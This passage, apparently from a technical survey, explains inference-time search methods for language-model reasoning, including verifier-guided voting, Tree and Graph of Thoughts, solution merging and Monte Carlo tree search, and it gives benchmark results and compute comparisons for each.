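4. If all C candidates fail, pick one of them with probability proportional to w / (1 − w).

The exponent α sets how much weight the method gives the verifier. At α = 0, the program accepts every step and VGSC becomes ordinary majority voting. Without the limit in step 3, each possible step would appear with probability proportional to P × w, as intended. The formula in step 4 corrects for the higher rejection rate of candidates with a low w.

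Suppose one candidate has V = 0.95 and Q = 0.8, and another has V = 0.9 and Q = 0.6. At α = 1, their chances of acceptance are 76% and 54%. At α = 10, they are 6.4% and 0.2%, so the program will probably reject both. If it then has only these two to choose from, it picks the better one 97% of the time. With strong guidance, VGSC therefore comes close to choosing the best of C next steps within each solution.

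The program often reaches the fallback in step 4, although the paper calls this relatively infrequent. With C = 5, it did so in 46% of all steps at α = 1 and in 67% at α = 10. The rate at α = 10 was 20% on MATH and 81% on OlympiadBench, a set of harder competition problems. The paper's guarantee of exact sampling does not cover steps that use the fallback.

A large α also magnifies the verifier's mistakes. If the logarithm of the verifier's score for a solution is off by at most δ, the paper proves that the error moves at most tanh(αδ/2) of the probability to other solutions. For δ = 0.1, an error of about 10% in the score, the bound is 5% at α = 1 and 46% at α = 10.

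### One generator, fifteen settings

*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* compares most of the methods above on the same problems. The generator was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B supplied V, and a version of it trained on sampled continuations supplied Q. The tests covered MATH, OlympiadBench, science questions (ScienceQA), common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) and 100 logic puzzles about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie.

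Beam search and VGSC used N = 5 and C = 5, and twisted sequential Monte Carlo used 25 particles. Distinct leaf enumeration systematically explores the generator's likely next tokens, so its 25 solutions are all different, and then takes a weighted vote. The last two columns give generated tokens and trillions of operations per MATH problem.

| Method | MATH | Olympiad | Science | Common sense | Logic | Average | Tokens | Operations |
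|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 70.6 | 33.6 | 56.0 | 35.1 | 44.2 | 47.9 | 587 | 2.1 |
| Majority voting, 5 | 75.2 | 35.4 | 59.0 | 40.9 | 54.6 | 53.0 | 2,928 | 9.1 |
| Majority voting, 25 | 76.5 | 38.7 | 63.4 | 46.6 | 56.0 | 56.2 | 14,778 | 44.6 |
| Weighted voting, 5 | 78.0 | 38.6 | 61.5 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 54.5 | 2,964 | 52.0 |
| Weighted voting, 25 | 80.5 | 43.6 | 67.0 | 49.8 | 56.2 | 59.4 | 14,791 | 253.1 |
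| Distinct leaf enumeration | 78.6 | 43.8 | 67.5 | 52.8 | 60.4 | 60.6 | 14,655 | 248.8 |
| Beam search by V, top solution | 77.4 | 38.5 | 44.8 | 31.1 | 38.0 | 46.0 | 19,837 | 338.9 |
| Beam search by Q, top solution | 80.1 | 43.8 | 64.8 | 49.9 | 55.0 | 58.7 | 12,337 | 211.4 |
| Beam search by V, vote | 78.4 | 41.1 | 62.1 | 46.7 | 56.6 | 57.0 | 19,911 | 340.1 |
| Beam search by Q, vote | 79.0 | 43.8 | 66.6 | 49.5 | 64.5 | 60.7 | 12,639 | 216.5 |
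| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 78.7 | 42.4 | 65.2 | 46.3 | 55.0 | 57.5 | 15,045 | 287.7 |
| VGSC, α = 1 | 80.1 | 43.3 | 66.5 | 51.1 | 56.5 | 59.5 | 10,138 | 194.5 |
| VGSC, α = 5 | 81.2 | 44.4 | 70.1 | 54.1 | 59.5 | 61.9 | 13,839 | 264.8 |
| VGSC, α = 10 | 81.1 | 45.0 | 70.3 | 54.5 | 64.5 | 63.1 | 15,179 | 290.2 |
| VGSC, α = 20 | 80.6 | 45.4 | 69.6 | 54.4 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 16,093 | 307.6 |

Majority voting with 25 samples scored higher on average than weighted voting with 5 (56.2% against 54.5%) and used less compute (44.6 against 52.0 trillion operations). Weighted voting did better on MATH, which is in the verifier's training domain, and worse on the science, common-sense and logic questions. When the verifier is almost five times as large as the generator, using the compute for more votes can work better.

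Beam search guided by step correctness did worse on average than a single sample, at about 160 times the compute. Taking a majority vote over its five solutions, instead of trusting the top score, raised the average from 46.0% to 57.0%. Ranking prefixes by Q also helped a lot. The same table therefore contains both a very bad beam search and a fairly good one, and the difference lies entirely in the score and the final choice. (Widening the beam can also make it worse, for reasons that a later section explains.)

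Twisted sequential Monte Carlo scored lower than weighted voting with the same number of solutions, unlike in the earlier mathematics experiments. This version used Q instead of its square root and did not limit resampling to five rounds, which may explain part of the difference.

VGSC had the best average, 2.4 points above the best beam search. The way it uses the scores seems to matter, since it reached 61.8% with V as its only guide and α = 10, while beam search guided by V and followed by a vote reached 57.0%. But VGSC's lead over simpler methods is smaller than it appears in the table. Weighted voting with 25 samples rises from 59.4% to 61.1% if it scores each solution by its lowest step score instead of the product of its step scores, mostly because of the logic puzzles.

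The compute figures for VGSC and twisted sequential Monte Carlo are also too low for the experiment as run. They are calculated as if V and Q shared most of their computation, but the experiment used two separate 7-billion-parameter models. Counting both in full raises VGSC at α = 10 from 290 to about 470 trillion operations, enough for roughly 265 plain votes. The table stops at 25 votes, so it doesn't show how much of VGSC's lead would remain at equal compute.

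Results with other generators were mixed. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 34.1% with one sample and reached 63.3% with VGSC. Beam search by Q with a vote reached 61.1% with less than half the compute of VGSC, and weighted voting with 25 samples reached 55.3%. For Gemma3-4B-Instruct, which was right on more than half the problems to begin with, VGSC and weighted voting with 25 samples nearly tied at 70.4% and 70.2%, and the paper estimates almost the same compute for both.

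With a much smaller verifier, VGSC matched majority voting using about a quarter less compute. When the paper's 19-million-parameter probes, which read the generator's internal state, replaced the Qwen verifiers, VGSC scored 54.9% at α = 10 with 35 trillion operations and 56.2% at α = 20 with slightly more than 35 trillion. Majority voting with 25 samples scored 55.5% with 48 trillion.

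## Trees and graphs of thoughts scored by the model itself

The searches in the previous section rely on a trained step scorer, but a language model can also rate its own partial solutions when prompted. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) builds a search on this idea and calls each step a "thought". GPT-4 both generates and verifies the thoughts, without further training.

### The parts of Tree of Thoughts

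Applying the method to a new task takes four decisions.

1. **Size of a thought.** It can be one word in a crossword, one line of arithmetic or a whole plan for an essay. It has to be small enough for the model to produce varied candidates and large enough for the model to judge whether a candidate is promising.
2. **Generation.** Independent samples work for long thoughts, which differ from each other anyway. Short thoughts would often repeat, so one prompt asks for several different next steps in a single reply.
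3. **Rating.** The model can rate each prefix separately, for instance as sure, maybe or impossible. It can also compare several prefixes and vote for the best one, which suits tasks such as writing, where a single rating means little.
4. **Order of search.** Breadth-first search is here a beam search with the model's own ratings as the scores. Depth-first search follows the most promising thought as far as it can. When a rating falls below a threshold, it backtracks, which means that it returns to the previous prefix and tries the next candidate there.

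### One puzzle from start to finish

In the Game of 24, a player gets four numbers and has to make 24 from them with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using each number exactly once. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4). A thought is one operation that replaces two numbers with their result, so three thoughts complete a puzzle.

The first prompt asks for possible operations. A second prompt asks the model to try a few combinations of the remaining numbers and rate the chance of reaching 24. Four candidates might fare like this (the ratings are illustrative):

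| First operation | Numbers left | Quick attempts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | (10 − 4) × 4 = 24 | sure |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | 6 × (13 − 9) = 24 | sure |
| 9 − 4 = 5 | 5, 10, 13 | 28, 18, 8 | maybe |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | 36, 16, 10 | impossible |

Suppose the search can keep only three prefixes, so it drops the last one and generates possible second operations for the others. The first prefix can continue with 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6 (sure), or with 4 + 4 = 8, which leaves 8 and 10 (impossible). The second can continue with 13 − 9 = 4, which also leaves 4 and 6. The third round multiplies 4 by 6 to get 24.

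The "maybe" was a mistake, because no combination of 5, 10 and 13 makes 24, but it wasted only some tokens and a place in the beam. If the model had rated every good prefix "impossible", the search would have failed to solve the puzzle. The example also shows a limit of trees. Two branches reached the same pair of numbers, but the search treats them as different nodes and uses tokens to extend both.

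### Results on three tasks

Yao and colleagues used 100 fairly hard puzzles, numbers 901 to 1,000 in a list of 1,362 ordered by how long people take to solve them. During the search, the model rated each candidate three times.

| Method, with GPT-4 | Solved | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| One chain of reasoning | 4% | not given |
| Majority vote over 100 chains | 9% | about $0.47 |
| 100 answers without reasoning, any correct | 33% | $0.13 |
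| 100 chains, any correct | 49% | $0.47 |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping 1 prefix | 45% | not given |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping 5 prefixes | 74% | $0.74 |

The two "any correct" rows report coverage. Coverage is a fair baseline on this task because a short program can check the answers, as in Countdown. If each chain had a 4% chance of solving any given puzzle, 100 chains would cover 98% of the puzzles. The actual coverage was 49%, so GPT-4 almost never solved about half of the puzzles by sampling. Around 60% of the chains had failed after the first operation, so rejecting bad first operations saves a lot of computation.

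The search cost 57% more than the 100 chains, although Yao and colleagues list fewer tokens for it (5,500 generated and 1,400 in prompts, compared with 6,700 and 2,200). At GPT-4's prices at the time, $0.06 per 1,000 generated tokens and $0.03 per 1,000 prompt tokens, the search's listed tokens would have cost $0.37, but its listed cost is $0.74. About 14,000 prompt tokens would account for the difference, so the listed prompt figure is probably ten times too low. If so, the search processed about twice as many tokens as the chains.

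*Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) reran the comparison on the same puzzles and counted queries and tokens. With GPT-4, the simpler methods levelled off early and Tree of Thoughts beat them by a wide margin at equal budgets, so its larger budget does not explain the win. With the weaker GPT-3.5, Tree of Thoughts did considerably worse than voting.

In the rerun, a cheap rater was nearly as good as an expensive one. GPT-4 in both roles solved 76% of the puzzles for $1.60 each, while GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 as the rater solved 72% for $0.34. Accuracy collapsed when prefixes were chosen at random, so the ratings did matter, but the proposals mattered more. In the original experiments, using GPT-3.5 only as the rater lowered the result from 74% to 64%, and using it only to propose operations lowered it to 31%. *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (2024) likewise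 concludes that larger models are better mainly at generating thoughts, not at telling good ones from bad.

The writing task asked for four paragraphs that end in four given, unrelated sentences. GPT-4 wrote five plans, voted for one, wrote five passages from it and voted again. It then graded the results for coherence from 1 to 10. Tree search averaged 7.56 at $0.32 per final passage, compared with 6.93 at $0.07 for writing one plan and one passage. In a blind comparison, some of the paper's authors preferred the tree search passage in 41 of 100 pairs and the other in 21. But revising one passage up to five times scored 7.67, slightly more than tree search. The experiment also had no best-of-five baseline, so it doesn't show whether choosing a plan first is better than choosing only among finished passages.

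Tree of Thoughts tested depth-first search on 20 small crosswords of ten words each. After each word, GPT-4 checked whether the remaining clues could still fit the letters on the board. If it judged that no word fit a clue, such as "To heap" with the pattern t, m, blank, s, blank, the search backtracked. The search got 60% of the words right and solved four puzzles, while a single chain of thought got 15.6% of the words right. The search also used far more compute, since it could take up to 100 steps with several model calls in each.

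Removing backtracking lowered the share of correct words to 20%, though that version could take only 20 steps, which may explain part of the loss. When rating boards, GPT-4 also mistook the obsolete word "agend" for a typing error, so it could reject a correct board. When the search ignored such rejections, it found the full solution to four puzzles, three of which the normal search had missed, but it returned only one of the four because its rule for choosing the final board was poor.

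### Why these tasks suit the method

A prefix in the Game of 24 is easy to judge because there are only 108 ways to finish when three numbers remain, and six when two remain. The whole puzzle has only 3,888 sequences of operations, counting both orders of subtraction and division, so an ordinary program can try them all instantly. The first line of a proof can't be checked this way. Wei and colleagues find in their survey that tree search works best where there is a reliable test of the final answer, or at least a very accurate way to compare candidates.

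The method added much less on ordinary questions. On 100 GSM8K problems, GPT-4 scored 86% with one chain and 90% with a small tree of five strategies and five solutions. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts, the scores were 82% and 83%. Yao and colleagues suggest that search may be unnecessary on tasks the model already does well.

Newer models have also weakened the case for search on the Game of 24. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) still uses the original 100 puzzles as a test. *MDToC* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 9% on the game with one chain and 88% with Tree of Thoughts. But *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 99.2% of a different set of puzzles with almost no search, averaging 1.13 attempts per puzzle.

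Reasoning models did less well on a harder test in *A Fragile Number Sense* (Rahman and Mishra, 2025). In June 2025, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 still struggled to search efficiently for solutions. Each prompt contained 25 puzzles, and the models were not allowed to run code, because a program could have solved them all by brute force. These models are now old, and a leading model from late 2026 would almost certainly solve such puzzles in one chain or write the program.

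### Self-rating combined with the generator's probabilities

A self-rating can also be a number instead of a word. Xie, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Guided Beam Search for Reasoning*, asked the model a multiple-choice question about each new step and used the probability of the option "correct" as its score C. They combined C with P, the probability that the generator gave the step:

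score of a prefix = product over its steps of P^λ × C^(1 − λ)

With λ = 0.5, a step with P = 0.64 and C = 0.25 contributes 0.40, and a less likely step with P = 0.25 and C = 0.81 contributes 0.45. Using only one of the two factors lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 80.2% to 77.1% or 74.5%, depending on the factor.

The program draws k prefixes without replacement, with probability proportional to exp(score / τ), instead of always keeping the top ones. This approaches ordinary beam search when τ is small. Increasing τ keeps more variety, which helps if the program chooses the final answer by voting over the finished solutions.

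With Codex, an early OpenAI model that wrote its steps as lines of Python, the search followed by a vote reached 85.5% on GSM8K, compared with 80.4% for a plain vote over programs. The search used 550,000 tokens per problem, about 74 times as many as the plain vote's 7,400. The version of the search that returned a single solution did no better than the plain vote, scoring 80.2% with 27,700 tokens, almost four times as many.

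Xie and colleagues also ran a fairer test, with Llama-2-13B and only two candidates per prefix:

| Benchmark | Voting | Tokens | Guided search | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 41.8% | 13,900 | 46.1% | 12,600 |
| SVAMP (short word problems) | 71.2% | 5,900 | 74.6% | 5,000 |
| TabMWP (problems with tables) | 43.7% | 1,900 | 49.6% | 1,200 |
| StrategyQA | 71.0% | 2,700 | 70.6% | 2,600 |
| CommonsenseQA | 74.4% | 1,200 | 74.0% | 1,200 |

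Self-rating beat voting on arithmetic with slightly less compute but did not help with common-sense questions. On arithmetic, the self-rating score C was clearly higher for right solutions than for wrong ones, while on common-sense questions the two groups had nearly the same scores. With Codex on GSM8K, the gain over a single unguided program was larger for longer solutions, rising from 5.5 points for those under seven lines to 9.8 points for those of nine or more. One correct program still got low scores, apparently because of its poor variable names.

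### Graph of Thoughts

In a tree, each thought has one parent, so two branches that each contain half of a good solution cannot be merged. *Graph of Thoughts* (Besta, Blach and colleagues, 2023) allows a thought to have several parents. The model receives several earlier thoughts in one prompt and merges them into a new one. A thought can also have an edge to itself, which means the model gets its own text back to improve.

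Their main example is sorting a long list of digits, with many repeats. GPT-3.5 made mistakes on long lists, mostly by losing or adding copies of a digit. The graph version follows the old merge-sort algorithm:

1. Split the list, for instance 64 digits into four lists of 16.
2. Have the model sort each short list several times, and keep the best attempt.
3. Have the model merge the sorted lists in pairs, again several times, and keep the best merge.
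4. Merge the two results into one list, and refine it if errors remain.

A program, not the model, scores every attempt. It counts the neighbouring pairs in the wrong order and adds the number of missing or surplus copies of each digit. If the input is 3, 1, 0, 1, 7, 2, 1, 9 and the output is 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 9, 7, the error is 2, because 9 comes before 7 and one copy of 1 is missing. An error of zero means the list is sorted correctly.

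For lists of 128 digits, the graph's median error was about 62% lower than that of Tree of Thoughts, at less than 69% of the cost. Its advantage over a cheaper, deeper version of the tree grew with the length of the list: the graph was barely better for 32 digits, 61% better for 64 and 69% better for 128.

Much of this gain probably comes from splitting the list. A person who knew merge sort wrote the graph's plan, while the tree had to sort the full list in every attempt. The experiment therefore compares a good algorithm with no algorithm as much as a graph with a tree. The other tasks Besta and colleagues tested also divide naturally into parts: finding the common elements of two sets, counting the countries named in a text, and combining several confidentiality agreements into one. Even in these tasks, every prompt repeats the instructions and worked examples, and this repetition can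 outweigh what splitting saves when the pieces get small.

Most reasoning problems cannot be split this cleanly into independent parts. The second half of a geometry proof depends on the first, and nobody can plan the splits and merges before knowing roughly how the proof goes. The Game of 24 does not split either, and the graph had only a small lead over the tree on it in the *MDToC* experiments. The graph solved 90% of the puzzles with GPT-4o and 81% with GPT-4-Turbo, compared with 88% and 74% for the tree.

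### Merging whole solutions

Merging does not need a plan if the things to merge are complete attempts at the same problem. A solution with a wrong answer may contain a correct lemma, and another may contain the step that the first one got wrong. Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, turned this into a loop that needs no scores:

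1. Sample N solutions.
2. Draw N random groups of K solutions from this population.
3. For each group, show the model the problem and the K solutions, and ask for one improved solution. The N results replace the old population.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for T rounds, then return a random member.

With K = 1, the method is ordinary self-refinement. The experiments used N = 16, K = 4 and T = 10 with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model. Majority voting used the same number of generated solutions, 160 per problem.

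| Method | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 43.9% | 27.2% | 49.6% | 41.9% |
| Self-refinement, 10 rounds | 53.3% | 39.2% | 51.4% | 43.5% |
| Majority voting | 68.3% | 35.0% | not applicable | 48.2% |
| One round of merging | 56.5% | 36.2% | 51.9% | 45.9% |
| Ten rounds of merging | 73.2% | 47.6% | 56.7% | 47.4% |

Merging beat voting by about one and a half questions out of 30 on AIME and almost four on HMMT, but voting was slightly better on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. Merging also works on programs, where voting is impossible. Both methods generated the same number of solutions, but merging used more computation. Each merge reads four solutions before it writes one, so by the usual count of operations it takes about five times as much computation as an independent solution of the same length. More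 samples might not have helped voting much, since it is usually close to its limit at 160.

Refining a single solution did clearly worse than merging, and on AIME it also did far worse than voting. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) found the same weakness in models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters: two well-known refinement methods did worse than repeated sampling with the same number of tokens. The largest improvement came from raising the group size K from 1 to 2, and groups of more than three added little on most tasks.

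Most of the gain seems to come from closing the selection gap. On the mathematics problems, coverage of the population stayed roughly constant from round to round, while the accuracy of its average member rose towards coverage. Merging therefore mainly spread correct answers that the population already contained. On LiveCodeBench, coverage fell by 6 to 8%, so some correct programs were lost. A larger population can reach higher accuracy but needs more rounds to do so. With ten rounds, very large populations did slightly worse on AIME.

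The method also helped a much stronger model. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a hidden rule, it raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 37.8% to 59.3%. That score beat Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google's system for long reasoning, at about a tenth of the cost.

Training a model to solve problems from scratch can make it worse at merging candidate solutions. On four of five benchmarks, the Qwen model did worse with this loop after standard reinforcement learning than before it. When Venkatraman and colleagues added training prompts that contained four candidate solutions, the trained model did better than the original on four of the five.

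### Recombining parts under sub-goals

Random groups waste effort if the solutions in them share the same flaw. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search*, choose pairs that complement each other. The model first breaks the problem into sub-goals and writes a check for each, such as a small test program. A candidate's score for a goal g is

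s(g) = α × V(g) + (1 − α) × (average of s over the sub-goals of g)

where V(g) is the result of the check, from 0 to 1. Suppose α is 0.5 and the problem has two sub-goals. Candidate A meets only the first and candidate B only the second, and neither solves the whole problem. Each scores 0.25. For a pair, the program takes the better result on every check, so A and B together score 0.5, while two copies of A would score 0.25. Pairs with high scores are more likely to become parents.

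Besides writing more steps, the search can make new candidates in four ways inspired by genetics. It can combine the contents of two candidates, move a useful step from one to the other, join the start of one to the end of the other, or delete a weak step from one candidate. When cutting and pasting would produce nonsense, as in a tightly argued solution, the search prompts the model to make the equivalent change by rewriting.

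Xu and colleagues compared it with voting and with Monte Carlo tree search, a search by repeated trials, at the same compute per problem:

| Generator | AIME 2024–25: voting | Tree search | Recombination | LiveCodeBench: voting | Tree search | Recombination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 28.3% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 27.8% | 30.6% | 31.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.3% | 38.3% | 39.4% | 26.3% | 30.3% | 33.1% |
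| Qwen3-14B | 46.7% | 43.3% | 49.4% | 29.4% | 34.0% | 37.1% |

On AIME, the gain over voting was one or two questions out of 60, too few to matter much. On programming problems, the gain was 4 to 8 points over voting, a weak baseline there, and 1 to 3 points over tree search. The model can check a program by running small tests on it, but a check it writes for a contest answer may miss the error.

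The gains were larger on open problems with an exact score. One task was to pack circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. With GPT-5 as the generator, ShinkaEvolve, an existing evolutionary program, averaged 2.478 over three runs, and adding the new method raised the average to 2.623. The best run with the new method reached 2.632, just short of the best human result of 2.634.

In a separate experiment, Xu and colleagues used the search to find examples for training a small model on knights-and-knaves puzzles. The model improved less when the search left out the recombination steps. When the search left out the sub-goal checks instead, the model did about as well as one trained on ordinary samples, or worse, because the search then had no means of separating improvements from other new combinations.

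## Monte Carlo tree search and language agents

Monte Carlo tree search keeps revising its estimate of each prefix, whereas beam search scores a prefix once and keeps or discards it based on that score. The search raises or lowers a prefix's value depending on how solutions that pass through it turn out, so it can return to a branch that looked poor at first. The method comes from game-playing programs, most famously those for Go. Its language-model versions treat a reasoning step, or an action such as a click on a web page, as a move.

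### The four phases

The search grows a tree from the problem by repeating the same kind of trial many times:

1. Select: start at the root and move to one child at each level until reaching a node that has no children yet.
2. Expand: sample several possible next steps from that node and add each as a child.
3. Roll out: continue from one of the new children to a final answer, and score the answer.
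4. Back up: update the visit count and average score of every node on the path back to the root.

During selection, the search has to divide its trials between branches that have done well and branches it has barely tried. The usual rule is UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), which picks the child with the highest value of

UCT = Q + c × √(ln N ÷ n)

where Q is the child's average score, n is its number of visits, N is the parent's number of visits, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The square root is large for a child with few visits, and a child with none always comes first.

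Suppose the parent has 10 visits, branch A has averaged 0.6 over 6 visits and branch B has averaged 0.4 over 3. With c = 1, A's UCT value is 0.6 + 0.62 = 1.22 and B's is 0.4 + 0.88 = 1.28, so the search tries B next. If that trial fails and scores 0, B's average falls to 0.3 and its UCT value to 1.07, and the search returns to A. If the trial scores 1, B's UCT value rises to 1.32 and the search tries B again. With c = 0.5, the search would have chosen A first, since A's UCT value would have been 0.91 and B's 0.84.

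Searches also differ in how they back up values. A branch with one success in ten trials has a value of 0.1 if the search backs up the average and 1 if it backs up the maximum. According to Wei and colleagues, searches for mathematics usually use averages or sums, while searches for code usually use the maximum, since one program that passes its tests is enough.

### A model that predicts the next state

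*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) introduced RAP (reasoning via planning), an early version of Monte Carlo tree search for language models. In RAP, the same language model proposes actions and predicts the state that each action leads to. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, an action moves a block and the state describes where all the blocks are. In a math word problem, an action is a smaller question and the state lists the quantities found so far.

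RAP also gives each action a reward. In Blocksworld, the reward combines the model's log-probability for the action with the number of goal conditions that the predicted state meets. For word problems, it combines the model's rating of the smaller question with the agreement among several sampled answers to it. *Chain-in-Tree* (2025) points out that models behind a commercial interface may not expose the token-level scores that the original RAP relies on, so a search with a model that doesn't needs another kind of evaluator.

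Hao and colleagues tested RAP on Blocksworld with LLaMA-33B, an early open model:

| Method | 2-move puzzles | 4-move puzzles | 6-move puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, one plan | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B, ten plans, any correct | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| GPT-4, one plan | 50% | 63% | 40% |
| LLaMA-33B with RAP, 10 trials | 100% | 86% | 26% |
| LLaMA-33B with RAP, 20 trials | 100% | 88% | 42% |

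In one puzzle, the single plan met the second goal first, which blocked the first goal. RAP made the same mistake in its early trials, then tried another order and solved the puzzle. But unlike the single plans, RAP's search offered the model only legal moves and used a reward that counted the goals already met. The results in the table therefore reflect this extra information as well as the search.

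On GSM8K, where such help isn't available, the gain was smaller. LLaMA-33B scored 29.4% with one chain of reasoning and 46.8% with a vote over ten. After ten trials, RAP scored 48.6% when it returned the best path and 51.6% when it combined the answers from all ten. A RAP trial generates several candidates for each step and several answers to each smaller question, so ten trials take considerably more computation than ten chains.

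### Why rollouts are costly

A Go program can play out a game with quick, nearly random moves, but a language model has to write the rest of the solution token by token. If a solution has ten steps of 100 tokens each, a rollout from the end of the third step takes 700 tokens and produces one right or wrong answer, which gives very little information about the continuation value. If the true value is 50%, the average of eight rollouts has a standard error of 18 percentage points, and reducing the error to 5 points takes 100 rollouts.

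*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* used eight rollouts per estimate to produce 1.5 million step labels from about 12,000 training problems. If every label needed eight separate rollouts, the total would be 12 million. A developer runs these rollouts once to train a scorer, whereas a search at inference time needs new rollouts for every problem. Wei and colleagues give 16 to 128 rollouts as typical for mathematics and 20 to 50 for agents.

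Without an answer key, the search also needs a way to judge the answer that a rollout produces. *Mutual Reasoning Makes Smaller LLMs Stronger Problem-Solvers* (2024) introduced rStar, which ran 32 rollouts per problem, had a second model complete solutions from their opening steps, and favoured solutions on which the two models agreed. On GSM8K, with the weakest of five generators, the full method scored 63.9%, compared with 27.2% for a plain vote over the solutions in the tree. With the strongest generator, it scored 90.7%, compared with 90.4% for the vote.

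A learned value function can replace the rollout. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, used a neural network trained to estimate the chance of winning from any position, so its search could back up that estimate without finishing the game. *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to text, using a model trained to estimate the value of continuing from each prefix. The search expands a node, scores the new children immediately, and backs up those scores.

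One version commits to a step after a fixed number of trials and cannot go back. It chooses child a with probability

N(a)^(1/τ) ÷ Σ N(b)^(1/τ), summed over all children b

where N is the visit count and τ is a temperature. Visit counts of 6 and 3 give probabilities of 67% and 33% at τ = 1, and 80% and 20% at τ = 0.5. Another version restarts from the problem for every search and can keep going until it has enough complete answers, so it can make use of a larger budget.

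Evaluation that takes less compute also makes deeper trees practical. Feng and colleagues searched up to 64 levels deep, with a single token per node at that depth, compared with at most 10 levels in Tree of Thoughts and 7 in RAP. Single-token nodes allow the search to branch on the model's actual token choices, but a solution of several hundred tokens would need a far deeper tree. Using a whole sentence for each node keeps the tree shallow but limits the search to the few sentences sampled. For GSM8K, Feng and colleagues allowed at most six sentences per node, and repeated searches of the same tree could not add new ones.

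### Search as a source of training data

AlphaZero also used search to improve its network. The search found better moves than the network would choose alone, the network learned to imitate them, and the next search started from the stronger network. Feng and colleagues proposed the same loop for language models, and *rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 747,000 mathematics problems with known answers.

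Each step in rStar-Math is a piece of Python code with the reasoning written as a comment. A program runs the code of all the steps so far and discards the new step if the code fails. This removes some errors, though code that runs can still compute the wrong thing. A completed solution scores +1 if its answer is right and −1 if it is wrong, and the search adds that score to the total of every step on the path. A step's Q is its total divided by its number of visits. For example, if six of eight solutions through a step are right, its Q is (6 − 2) ÷ 8 = 0.5.

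Guan and colleagues found these values good enough to separate good steps from bad ones but too noisy to use as exact training targets. They therefore trained the scorer on comparisons. For each prefix, they took two next steps with high Q that had led to right answers and two with low Q that had led to wrong ones, and minimised

loss = −log σ(r_good − r_bad), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

Here r is the model's score for a step. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69, and a lead of 2 for the good step reduces the loss to 0.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so the scorer doesn't have to learn an exact value for each step, such as 0.6 or 0.7.

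The first of four rounds used a 236-billion-parameter generator. Later rounds used a 7-billion-parameter generator, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on the best solutions from the round before. The table shows its accuracy after each round. The runs with search produced 8 solutions per MATH problem and 16 per AIME problem.

| Generator and scorer | MATH, alone | MATH, with search | AIME 2024, alone | AIME 2024, with search |
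|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.8% | not given | 0.0% | not given |
| Round 1 | 69.6% | 75.2% | 3.3% | 10.0% |
| Round 2 | 73.6% | 86.6% | 10.0% | 43.3% |
| Round 3 | 75.8% | 87.0% | 16.7% | 46.7% |
| Round 4 | 78.4% | 89.4% | 26.7% | 50.0% |

Training on the search's solutions raised the MATH score by almost 20 points without any search at inference time, and adding search raised it by another 11. Increasing the number of solutions to 64 added only 0.6 points on MATH and one more correct answer on AIME. The final scores were close to those of o1-mini. This kind of search also beat best-of-N with an outcome reward model, though the two methods used different scorers.

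Most of the improvement in search between the first and last rounds came from the scorer. When Guan and colleagues kept the round-1 generator but used the round-4 scorer, accuracy on MATH rose from 75.2% to 87.0%. The round-1 scorer was poor because its training values came from only eight rollouts per problem.

The search also produced better training data than ordinary sampling. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 78.4% on MATH after training on the search's solutions, 73.4% after training on correct solutions that an outcome reward model picked from 32 samples, and 72.4% after training on randomly chosen correct samples. All three sets contained two correct solutions per problem. The model reached 69.6% after training on a public dataset of GPT-4 solutions.

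Guan and colleagues generated 16 solutions for each of 747,000 problems in every round, or about 12 million solutions per round. In the last round, they ran 64 and then up to 128 further trials on unsolved problems. The share of problems with at least one correct solution rose from 60% in the first round to 90% in the last. They then checked 20 of the remaining problems by hand and found that the answer key was wrong for 19 of them.

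### Agents that act and observe

RAP predicts what an action will do, but a language agent can carry out the action and read the result. In ReAct, a common design, the model alternates between written reasoning and actions such as looking up a page. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, October 2023) combined this design with Monte Carlo tree search in a method called LATS. Each node contains the task and all the actions and observations so far.

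LATS selects a node by UCT and samples several actions there, usually five. The environment executes each one and returns an observation, and only then does the model rate the result. A search query that brought up an irrelevant page can thus get a low rating even if it looked sensible beforehand. The value of a new node is

V = λ × (the model's rating) + (1 − λ) × (agreement among the sampled actions)

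where λ sets the weight of the two parts. The search continues from the highest-valued children to the end of the task. If the attempt fails, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong and what to do instead, and later trials include it in the prompt. A note such as "the film has two directors, so look up both" can carry over to a different branch, which a numerical score can't do.

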